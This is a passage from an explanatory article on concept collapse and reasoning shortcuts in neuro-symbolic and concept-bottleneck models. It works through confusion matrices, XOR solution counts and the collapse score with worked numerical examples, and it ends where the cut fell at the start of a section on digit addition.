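# Concept collapse in neuro-symbolic and concept-bottleneck models

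## What concepts are and how a model can mix them

Some neural networks classify an input in two steps, first describing it in named concepts and then deriving a label from those concepts. A concept is a property that a person could name and check, such as the presence of a pedestrian in a photograph. Concept collapse is a fault in which such a network uses the same concept for several distinct properties of its inputs, often with no loss of accuracy on the label. Engineers build these networks so that a user can read which concepts led to the label, and can change one by hand to see how the label changes. This requires the concept named "pedestrian" to respond to pedestrians, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

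*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small driving task as its running example, simplified from a dataset of real driving scenes called BDD-OIA. The input is an image from a car's dashboard camera, the label is "stop" or "go", and the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model has two parts. The first, the concept extractor, is a neural network that turns the image into a number for each concept, for instance 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The second, the inference layer, derives the label from these numbers, without access to the image.

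Here, "red light" can mean either the true concept, which is what a human annotator would record about the scene, or the learned concept, which is the number the extractor outputs under that name, whatever in the image determines that number.

### Two families of models

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the inference layer is a set of logical rules, usually written in advance by a person, and only the extractor learns. One of the two such systems that recur in experiments on concept collapse is DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. It computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations from which the rules derive that label. If the concepts are treated as independent, the numbers above give "stop" a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

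Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1 and arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "not". Training adjusts the extractor so that its concepts and the correct label together satisfy the rules as fully as possible.

The two systems differ only when the extractor is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues point out that when the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts, both systems return the label that ordinary logic would give. An extractor that is confident in the wrong concepts can therefore still yield the right label in either system, if the rules map those concepts to that label.

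A concept-bottleneck model has the same two parts but learns the second one as well. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to one unit per concept and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the annotation for its concept. They tested the method on knee x-rays, predicting the grade of arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, predicting one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the birds, the inference layer was linear, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the concept scores, with the weights learned in training. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred works on such models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a linear layer as the common choice because a person can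 read off how much each concept contributed.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, the model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network, and it did slightly better than the ordinary network on the x-rays. It got about 3 percent of the individual bird attributes wrong.

### What the training data annotate

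With label supervision, each training example pairs an input with its correct label and leaves the concepts blank. Concept supervision adds annotations of the concepts themselves. In the jointly trained bottleneck both enter one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

label error + λ × (sum of the errors on the single concepts)

The number λ sets how much weight the concept annotations get in training. At λ = 0 the annotations have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer whose units are named after concepts but aren't trained to match them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation, so it gives its bottleneck models annotations for a handful of concepts even where the other models in the comparison get none.

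Neuro-symbolic predictors usually train on labels alone. Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, and the written rules seem to make it unnecessary, because they already contain the names "pedestrian" and "red light". But the training signal reaches the extractor only by way of the label. DeepProbLog, for example, raises

p(label | image) = sum of p(concepts | image) over all concept combinations that yield the label

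and this sum is the same whether the probability sits on the true combination or on another one that yields the same label. For a scene with a pedestrian and no traffic light, "red light" does as well as "pedestrian". A solution that predicts the training labels correctly from concepts with the wrong meaning is called a reasoning shortcut, and concept collapse is one form that such a shortcut can take.

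### Reading a confusion matrix

To find out what an extractor has learned, an evaluator needs some inputs with annotated concepts, even if the training used none. The basic tool is the concept confusion matrix. Each row stands for a true concept, each column for a learned one, and each cell holds the number of inputs (or the share of them) with that true concept for which the model gave that learned concept. Take 300 invented scenes, a hundred each with a clear road, a red light and a pedestrian, and none with both a light and a pedestrian:

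| True concept ↓ / learned concept → | clear road | red light | pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| red light | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| pedestrian | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The bottom row shows the hundred scenes with a pedestrian, of which the model labeled 80 "pedestrian" and 20 "red light".

The F1 score condenses such a table into a number from 0 to 1. For each concept, it combines precision (the share of inputs the model assigned to the concept that belong there) with recall (the share of inputs belonging to the concept that the model found). For "pedestrian", precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84, which is low if either is low. The same calculation gives 0.86 for "red light" and 1 for "clear road". The unweighted average over the concepts, called macro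 F1, is 0.90. For every model, Bortolotti and colleagues report macro F1 for both the labels and the concepts, and a wide gap between the two is the usual sign of a reasoning shortcut.

A high concept F1 does not show which cue in the image the model used to predict the concept. Koh and colleagues caution that a model relying on a spurious cue can score well on its concepts if the test images share the biases of the training images. In their bird data, for example, they cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so every bird of a species has the same attributes. An extractor could in principle get the wing colour right by recognising the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined trained bottleneck models with tools that trace an output back to the image, and reported that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

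### Merging, swapping and leakage

A model can mix its concepts in more than one way. In merging, two or more true concepts go to one learned concept:

| True concept ↓ / learned concept → | clear road | red light | pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| red light | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| pedestrian | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Two rows now share a column, and the "pedestrian" column is empty. The label is still right in all 300 scenes because the rule is to stop in both cases. An empty column is the sign of merging, and the collapse score (Cls) is based on counting such columns. The model could also have merged the concepts the other way, by putting every red light under "pedestrian".

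In swapping, the true concepts stay apart but land under each other's names:

| True concept ↓ / learned concept → | clear road | red light | pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| red light | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| pedestrian | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Again all 300 labels are right. No column is empty, so counting empty columns does not reveal the fault. Macro F1 does reveal it, but gives the swapped model a lower score (0.33) than the merged one (0.56), although the swapped model is far easier to repair. Someone with a few annotated scenes can exchange its two column headings, after which every concept is correct. Renaming cannot help the merged model, because its output is the same for a pedestrian and for a red light. Marconato and colleagues therefore warn that matching names to concepts after training cannot undo a collapse. Neither number is enough without the other, and the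 matrix is more informative than both.

Leakage does not show up in the matrix at all. It arises because the extractor outputs graded scores, and a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose that the list of concepts includes "red light" but that nobody thought to include "pedestrian", and that scenes may now contain both:

| Scene | Score for "red light" | Answer if the cut is at 0.5 | Correct label |
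|---|---|---|---|
| red light and pedestrian | 0.75 | present | stop |
| red light only | 0.95 | present | stop |
| pedestrian only | 0.30 | absent | stop |
| neither | 0.05 | absent | go |

When its scores are converted to yes or no, the learned concept is right every time and its F1 is 1. Yet the four scores differ, and a trained inference layer that sets its own threshold at 0.2 gets every label right, including the stop for a pedestrian whom no concept mentions. Knab and colleagues write that when the list of concepts is too short for the task, information either gets lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it. Two of the three versions that Koh and colleagues tested feed the inference layer raw scores during training, while the third trains it on the annotated yes-or-no values, so it never learns to use the scores in between.

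Leakage can also make a correct human input cause an error. The usual way to set a concept by hand, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to overwrite its score with the 5th percentile of its observed values for "absent" or the 95th for "present". If a user correctly marks the red light as absent in the third scene, its score drops from 0.30 to 0.05. This erases the information about the pedestrian that the score carried, and the label changes to "go".

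In the strict sense, "concept collapse" means merging distinct true concepts into the same learned concept, which is how Marconato and colleagues use it. Looser uses cover all three kinds of mixing. Bortolotti and colleagues say collapse measures how far the learned concepts "mix" distinct true ones, which could be read in the looser sense. But they use the same formula as Marconato and colleagues, and a clean swap does not change its value.

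"Representation collapse" means that latent variables (the numbers a network computes internally) become uninformative. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) lists it separately from the blending of one concept into another, such as shape into colour. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) likewise distinguishes a collapse that discards information about the input from a mixing that keeps the information but combines several variables in each coordinate.

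Mixed concepts cause harm once someone relies on the concepts and not only on the label. Suppose a car's network has merged pedestrians into "red light". When the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation for the stop will be a red light that is not there. If an engineer corrects the false red light to "absent", this removes the only reason to stop, and the label becomes "go" with the pedestrian still on the road. If an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians during one.

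## Two bits and XOR: why merging concepts costs no accuracy

In the driving example, a pedestrian and a red light lead to the same action, so the label cannot separate them. The same problem arises in a task small enough that we can list every solution. The input is an image of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The extractor turns the image into two learned bits, a fixed rule computes their XOR, and training uses only images and labels.

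The two true bits form one of four concept vectors: 00, 01, 10 or 11. For each of these the extractor outputs some learned vector, and a remapping is the list of which true vector goes to which learned one. If the extractor is correct, its remapping is the identity: 00 stays 00, 01 stays 01, and so on. A remapping leaves every training label unchanged if

rule(remapping(g)) = rule(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data

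Every remapping that meets this condition, except the identity, is a reasoning shortcut. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) prove that the shortcuts can be counted this way under two assumptions, discussed below. For two bits, the count can be done by hand.

### The sixteen solutions

There are 4^4 = 256 ways to send four vectors to four vectors. XOR is 0 for 00 and 11, so each of these may go to 00 or 11. It is 1 for 01 and 10, so each of those may go to 01 or 10. With two options for each of four vectors, 16 remappings meet the condition:

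| | 00 becomes | 11 becomes | 01 becomes | 10 becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 | none (the intended solution) |
| 2 | 00 | 11 | 10 | 01 | the bits trade places |
| 3 | 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 | the bits trade places and both flip |
| 4 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 | both bits flip |
| 5 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 01 | merges 01 and 10 |
| 6 | 00 | 11 | 10 | 10 | merges 01 and 10 |
| 7 | 11 | 00 | 01 | 01 | merges 01 and 10 |
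| 8 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 10 | merges 01 and 10 |
| 9 | 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | merges 00 and 11 |
| 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 01 | merges 00 and 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 | merges 00 and 11 |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | merges 00 and 11 |
| 13 | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 | merges both pairs |
| 14 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 10 | merges both pairs |
| 15 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 | merges both pairs |
| 16 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | merges both pairs |

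Four of the sixteen are one to one, eight merge one pair, and four merge both pairs. All sixteen get every label right. A merge does not reduce accuracy as long as it only combines vectors with the same label, because the label does not depend on the difference between them.

In row 13, the first learned bit is always 0 and the second is the XOR of the two digits. The extractor has already computed the label, and the rule returns it unchanged. A user who reads the concepts will see the left digit reported as 0 in every image.

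A model trained to add two digits may well use the symbols for the left digit to describe the right one, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 survey. The names in the rules make this easy to overlook.

### Larger groups

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the count for any rule. If n concept vectors share a label, each may go to any of the n, which makes n^n possibilities, and the possibilities for different labels multiply. To avoid merging, each vector must take a target that no other vector has taken. That leaves n options for one vector, n − 1 for the next and so on, or n! in all. For XOR, half of the vectors have each label, and the share of solutions without a merge shrinks quickly:

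| Bits | Vectors per label | Solutions | Solutions without merging | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 65,536 | 576 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8 | about 281 trillion | about 1.6 billion | 0.0006% |

A label identifies the concepts only if a single concept vector produces it. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", only one vector produces "go" (neither is present), so "go" identifies the concepts. Three vectors produce "stop" (only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both). They can be remapped among themselves in 27 ways, and only 6 of those keep all three distinct.

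These counts do not give the probability that training will end in a particular solution, since the training procedure may favour some over others. Marconato, Teso and Passerini therefore also trained DeepProbLog on three-bit XOR. They gave it the true bits to rule out image-recognition errors, and it still learned a shortcut. They then added a reconstruction term, which rewards the model when a second network can recover the input from the learned concepts. This rules out merging, because no network can recover two different inputs from the same concepts. The model then kept its inputs apart but mapped them to the wrong concepts. Of the 576 solutions without merging, 575 are shortcuts.

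For a larger experiment in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues collected 30 models that fitted the labels of three-bit XOR almost perfectly for each of three systems: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss, a training penalty on concepts that contradict the rules. All 90 models had learned shortcuts. The training data already contained all eight combinations of bits, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. The result doesn't show whether the models merged concepts or swapped them, but the paper compares them to driving models that map all the concept vectors of a label to a single learned vector.

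### Processing each bit separately

So far, each learned bit could depend on both digits. Suppose instead that an engineer cuts the image in half and gives the extractor only the left digit for the first bit and only the right digit for the second. Each learned bit can then only copy its true bit, flip it, stay at 0 or stay at 1.

XOR changes whenever either true bit changes, so a model that keeps either bit constant would get half the labels wrong. Each bit must therefore be a copy or a flip, and if only one of them flips, every label is wrong. That leaves only rows 1 and 4 of the table, the identity and the flip of both bits, so swapping is still possible but merging is not.

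Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four digit images, with a separate network component for each digit. Averaged over five runs, label accuracy was 0.99, concept accuracy was 0.51, and the collapse score was 0.01, meaning the model merged almost no concepts. They take the concept accuracy of about one half as a sign that training did not favor the intended solution over a shortcut. A model would also get half the concepts right if it flipped two of the four bits, which leaves the XOR unchanged.

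Using the same network for every digit restricts the solutions further, since it must flip all the bits or none. Flipping all of them leaves the XOR unchanged with two or four bits but reverses every label with three, so with three bits only the intended solution is left. In the experiment with 30 models per system, the share of models with shortcuts fell from 100 percent to zero for all three systems when Marconato and colleagues made each learned bit depend only on its own true bit, which they call disentanglement. They mention a shared network as one way to achieve disentanglement, and the restriction it imposes may explain the result.

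The remedy requires concepts that an engineer can separate, which Bortolotti and colleagues point out is hard when one object has several attributes, such as a shape and a colour. It also depends on the training data. In a digit-addition task where training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, Marconato and colleagues processed the digits separately in every model, but concept F1 stayed below 1 percent without further measures.

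### Assumptions and the four factors behind the count

The count assumes invertibility and determinism. Invertibility means that the input determines the true concepts, so two different concept vectors never produce the same image. A pedestrian hidden behind a truck would violate this assumption. Determinism means that the rules assign exactly one label to each concept vector. The count also assumes that the model's list of concepts is the right one.

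It covers only extractors that map each true vector to a single learned vector. An extractor could also split its probability between vectors, for example by giving 00 and 11 a probability of one half each whenever the true vector is 00. The label would still be certain, so any two solutions can be mixed in infinitely many ways. Not every system can express every mixture. DeepProbLog usually treats the bits as independent, and two independent bits with probability one half each would also produce 01 and 10, which have the wrong label. Under both assumptions, Marconato and colleagues prove that in probabilistic systems every optimal extractor is a mixture of the remappings on the list. If the identity is the only entry, there are no shortcuts of any kind. Without determinism, there can be optimal extractors that are not mixtures of remappings.

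The same paper traces shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the combinations of concepts that the training data cover, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the architecture of the extractor. In the two-bit task, a change to any of them changes the count:

| Change to the two-bit task | Factor | Solutions | Solutions without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 16 | 4 |
| the model must also predict the AND of the bits | rules | 4 | 2 |
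| 11 never occurs in training | coverage | 32 | 4 |
| reconstruction term added | loss | 4 | 4 |
| each bit processed separately | architecture | 2 | 2 |
| AND as a second label, and separate bits | rules and architecture | 1 | 1 |

AND is 1 only for 11, so adding it as a second label separates 11 from 00 and leaves only 01 and 10 open to confusion. If 11 is missing from the training data, no label restricts which pair the model maps it to, so it has four options instead of two. The last row combines the AND label with separate processing of each bit. Neither is enough alone, but together they are. Separate processing leaves two possible mappings, the identity and the double flip, and the AND label rules out the double flip because turning 00 into 11 changes the AND.

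### Checking a task before training

For larger tasks the list is too long to write out. The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program called countrss that counts the solutions automatically. It represents a remapping as a grid of yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of a true and a learned concept value. A logical formula requires that each true value map to exactly one learned value and that the rules yield the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data. A program called a model counter then computes how many settings of the variables make the formula true (each such setting is called a "model"). A result above 1 means that the task has shortcuts. The check requires no training, and countrss can approximate the count for more complex tasks.

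For three-bit XOR with all eight combinations, Bortolotti and colleagues report a count of 24, which measures something different from the 65,536 above. The 24 fits a setting in which each learned bit depends on a different true bit. There are 6 ways to match the bits and 4 ways to treat each one (keep it, flip it, or fix it at 0 or 1), which gives 6 × 4^3 = 384 candidates. An unrestricted extractor has 8^8, almost 17 million. The 24 solutions are the 6 matchings, each with no bits flipped or with one of the three possible pairs flipped. They include the intended solution, and none of them merges concepts.

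With a single training example, the count rises to 192. Of these, 168 keep at least one learned bit constant and therefore merge concepts. So separate processing prevents merging only if the training data cover enough combinations.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a procedure that tries to prove a task has no shortcuts. It writes the rules and the training sums as constraints for an answer-set solver, a program that can list every solution to a set of logical rules. The procedure checks that the intended mapping satisfies all the constraints, then forbids that mapping and searches for another. If the solver finds none, the task is certified as having no shortcuts. Otherwise, each mapping it returns is a shortcut. The procedure can then repair the task by fixing the correct concept for one output on which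 the shortcut is wrong, and search again.

On XOR with digit images, the solver found one shortcut. It must be the one that swaps 0 and 1, because the same mapping applies to both images. Fixing the mapping for either 0 or 1 removes it.

Takemura and colleagues show that a simpler test, exchanging each pair of concept values and checking whether the constraints still hold, can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the successor of 2. Exchanging any two values violates a constraint, but shifting all three by one (to 1, 2, 0) satisfies them all. A full search, however, is slow in the worst case. They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every task.

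Whether a search can detect concept collapse depends on which mappings it includes. Takemura and colleagues develop their theory for one-to-one mappings, which cannot merge concepts, but they also ran the solver without this restriction. One of their tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended one-to-one mapping is valid, so the task has no shortcuts under the restriction. If merging is allowed, it has two. One of them reads a 2 as 3, a 3 as 2 and a 4 as 3, which still gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6 but merges 2 and 4.

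Two of the eight benchmark tasks passed the one-to-one check, and none passed when merging was allowed. The constraints for the four tasks with more complex scenes, including driving, came from only two to eight made-up samples, so a full training set could rule out some of the shortcuts found in those tasks.

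## The collapse score and how to compute it

Counting the solutions of a task shows which concepts a model could learn from it. The confusion matrix shows which ones a trained model did learn. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues printed such matrices and described them in words, noting for instance that one DeepProbLog model had found a shortcut that used only three digits. A year later, Bortolotti and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a number, the collapse score, which they included in their benchmark suite *rsbench*:

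Cls = 1 − p/m

The confusion matrix is m × m, and p is the number of columns with at least one non-zero entry. Each column stands for a learned concept, so p counts the concept values that the model output at least once on the test set. Cls is 0 if the model output all of them, and it increases as the model outputs fewer.

### From the matrix to the number

The concept "digit" has ten values, so m is 10. Suppose an extractor is tested on images of all ten digits but outputs only four of them. Six columns are empty, p is 4, and Cls = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The score doesn't depend on which four digits the extractor outputs, or which true digits it maps to each.

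The project page of *rsbench* gives an example of a shortcut for adding digits:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned digit | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The bottom row contains five different digits (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), so Cls is 0.5. Every digit is wrong, but Cls does not measure correctness.

A model always outputs something, so p is at least 1 and Cls can never reach 1. The maximum depends on m: it is 0.9 for ten digits and 0.5 for a single yes-or-no concept. This makes scores from tasks with different m hard to compare. On ten digits, a single run can only score a multiple of 0.1, but an average over several runs can fall between these values. Some publications give the score in percent. For example, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports a drop from 80 to 0 percent on a digit-addition task, which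 corresponds to a change from two digits in use to all ten.

For two-bit XOR, the concept values are the four vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the sixteen solutions listed earlier have only three different scores:

| Solutions | Learned vectors in use | Cls |
|---|---|---|
| the four that merge nothing | 4 | 1 − 4/4 = 0 |
| the eight that merge one pair | 3 | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |
| the four that merge both pairs | 2 | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 |

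A model that predicts every label correctly cannot score above 0.5 on this task, because it needs at least one vector for each of the two labels. A score that looks moderate can therefore mean that the model has merged as many vectors as it can without getting a label wrong.

The score also depends on what the matrix's rows and columns represent. For the XOR solution in which the first learned bit is always 0 and the second is the XOR of the two digits, a matrix built from whole vectors gives a score of 0.5. Pooling the individual bits into one matrix with two columns, for 0 and 1, gives a score of 0, because both values occur somewhere. Using a separate matrix for each bit gives 0.5 for the first bit and 0 for the second.

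### Many binary concepts

In a driving scene, each concept is present or absent, and several can be present at once. According to *rsbench*, the BDD-OIA dataset has 4,572 test images and annotates 21 such concepts, which allow 2^21 (about 2.1 million) different vectors. If the matrix had a column for every possible vector, even a perfect extractor would leave almost all the columns empty and get a collapse score above 0.99.

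Bortolotti and colleagues read each vector as a binary number, so that 101 becomes 5. The matrix has a row and a column only for vectors that occur in the test set, either as the true vector of some image or as a prediction. In this version, m is the number of distinct vectors in these two groups together. A column can then be empty only if it belongs to a true vector that the model never predicts, so the formula amounts to

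Cls = (number of true vectors never predicted) / (number of vectors that are true or predicted)

Predictions outside the set of true vectors make m larger, with results that are easy to misread. Suppose there are three concepts, in the order pedestrian, red light, green light, and the test set contains four true vectors: 000, 001, 010 and 100, or 0, 1, 2 and 4 as integers. Five invented extractors would score as follows:

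| What the extractor does | Vectors predicted | p | m | Cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gets everything right | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| reports a pedestrian as a red light | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| reports a pedestrian or a red light as both together | 0, 1, 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| reports a pedestrian as a red light, but makes four stray errors | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| reports the opposite of every concept | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

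Reporting a pedestrian as a red light merges the same two vectors as reporting either of them as both together. The score is higher in the second case because vector 6 never occurs in the test set, so predicting it adds a column to the matrix and leaves two true vectors unpredicted instead of one. The four stray errors halve the score, although the model still confuses pedestrians with red lights.

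The extractor that outputs the opposite value for every concept has the highest score of the five, even though it merges nothing and reversing its outputs would repair it. So a swap leaves the score at 0 only if the vectors it produces are also true vectors of other images in the test set.

A non-zero score on binary concepts therefore doesn't prove merging. Comparing p with the number of distinct true vectors is safer, because if the model predicts fewer distinct vectors than there are true ones, at least two true vectors must share a prediction. This test detects merging in both merging extractors without stray errors, which predict three vectors where four are true. It misses merging in the extractor with stray errors, which predicts seven.

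### Swaps, stray predictions and the rate of confusion

Even with a fixed list of concept values, the score can be 0 for a model with seriously wrong concepts. For example, swapping "red light" and "pedestrian", as in the earlier example, leaves no column empty. Concept F1 can also miss the swap, depending on how the evaluator computes it. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses Cls for models that learn the inference layer together with the concepts. Before computing concept F1, it matches the learned concepts to the true ones with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. A pure swap then changes neither F1 nor Cls. One of the models still had a concept F1 of only 0.49 with a Cls of 0.01, so its concepts were poor even after the best matching.

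A single stray prediction can also hide a merge. Take an invented test with 100 images of each of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a model that reads every 2 as a 1, with one exception:

| True digit ↓ / learned digit → | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 99 | 1 |

The exception lowers Cls from 0.33 to 0 by filling the last column, which would otherwise be empty. An incorrect prediction, such as a 0 misclassified as a 2, would have had the same effect.

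This makes the score sensitive to noise, and the sensitivity grows with the size of the test set. Suppose an extractor has reduced the ten digits to four but outputs each of the six others by accident once in a thousand digits. If these accidents are independent, an unused column stays empty over N digits with probability 0.999^N. In a test with 100 pairs of digits (N = 200), this probability is 0.82, and the expected score is 6 × 0.82 / 10 = 0.49. With 960 pairs, the size of the regular test set in one of the *rsbench* addition tasks, the probability is 0.15, and the expected score for the same extractor falls to 0.09.

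The formula has no threshold to prevent this. An evaluator could add one, such as counting a column as used only if it holds at least one percent of the predictions. But then a rare concept would count as unused even if the model recognised it correctly.

On the same images, another model could separate the 0 from the other digits but assign 1 and 2 at random:

| True digit ↓ / learned digit → | 0 | 1 | 2 |
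|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Cls is again 0, and would also be 0 if the model confused the two digits in only one image out of a hundred. For a user, the learned concepts 1 and 2 are as uninformative as if the model had merged them, since neither indicates which digit is in the image.

A training method can accidentally exploit this weakness. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* describes an entropy term that encourages a model to spread its outputs evenly over the available concepts. Such a term can fill empty columns, and so lower Cls, without making the concepts more accurate. A lower score after training with it is therefore weak evidence of better concepts.

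### The test set and its annotations

A column can also be empty because the test set lacks the concept. One *rsbench* task, MNAdd-Half, uses only images of the digits 0 to 4, although each digit concept has ten possible values. Besides the intended solution, the project page lists two shortcuts:

| What 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 become | Digits in use | Cls with five columns | Cls with ten columns |
|---|---|---|---|
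| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (intended) | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With ten columns, the correct extractor scores 0.5 only because the test images contain no digits from 5 to 9, so the five-column matrix is appropriate for this test. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which digits the test images contained and how many columns the matrix had.

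The amount of annotation the score requires depends on the version. For digits, p comes from the model's outputs alone and m is known in advance, so no one needs to label individual test images if the evaluator is sure that all ten digits occur in them. For binary vectors, m depends on which true vectors occur, so every test image needs a full set of concept annotations. BDD-OIA provides these, but Marconato and colleagues note that they are typically unavailable.

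### Comparison with accuracy and conditional entropy

Two other measures use the numbers in the cells. Concept accuracy is the share of inputs on the diagonal of the matrix. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the true concept that remains, on average, once someone knows the learned one. To compute it, take each column separately and let q be the share of its inputs that belong to a given true concept. The entropy of the column, in bits, is

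−(sum of q × log₂ q over the true concepts)

A column's entropy is 0 if the column contains only one true concept and 1 if it contains two in equal numbers. The conditional entropy is the average of the column entropies, weighted by the number of inputs in each column.

The following comparison of the three measures is calculated from invented matrices, not taken from a published experiment. In the matrix with one stray prediction, the column for 0 holds 100 images of a 0, so its entropy is 0. The column for 1 holds 100 images of a 1 and 99 of a 2, so its entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. The column for 2 holds a single image, so its entropy is 0. The average weighted by column size is (100 × 0 + 199 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 300 = 0.66 bits. If the learned digit gave no information about the true one, this average would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Accuracy is 201/300 = 0.67, and Cls is 0.

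The same calculation for other matrices with 100 images per digit gives:

| What the model does | Cls | Accuracy | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets every digit right | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| shifts every digit by one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reads every 2 as a 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| reads every 2 but one as a 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| assigns 1 and 2 at random | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| confuses 1 and 2 in 10% of cases | 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

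Conditional entropy separates a swap from a merge because a swap loses no information. One stray prediction hardly changes it, and it is the same for a complete merge as for random assignment. It doesn't detect wrong names, so accuracy should be reported with it. It also doesn't show why information was lost. A score of 0.31 bits could come from a model that is unsure about many images or from one that has completely merged a few concepts.

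Conditional entropy becomes unreliable with many binary concepts. An extractor for the BDD-OIA scenes could output a different vector for each of the 4,572 test images. Every column would then hold one image and have entropy 0, even if the vectors were random. None of the three measures detects leakage, so researchers who study bottleneck models measure it with others, such as the oracle and niche impurity scores.

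Cls is the most sensitive of the three when a model merges a rare concept into a common one. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 driving scenes, of which 500 show a clear road, 490 a red light and 10 a pedestrian. If a model reports all ten pedestrians as red lights and gets everything else right, its accuracy is 0.99 and the conditional entropy is only 0.07 bits, so the concepts look almost perfect by both measures. Cls is 0.33, and would be the same if pedestrians were as common as red lights. But if the model recognised just one of the ten pedestrians, Cls would be 0.

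## Adding handwritten digits: ten digits reduced to a few

In the XOR task, the rule doesn't determine the concepts even when the training data contain every combination of bits. Addition is less ambiguous. If a model classifies each digit separately and trains on enough different pairs, the sums determine every digit. With too few pairs, the model can give different digits the same label and still get every training sum right.

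The usual test case is MNIST-EvenOdd, called MNAdd-EvenOdd in *rsbench*. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. The model has the rule of addition built in and trains only on images and sums. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones.

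The even pairs come from an earlier task in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023), which has four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. For the odd digits, the calculations below assume 1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. The shortcut shown earlier from the *rsbench* project page uses five digits and satisfies all eight equations.

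### Solving the equations

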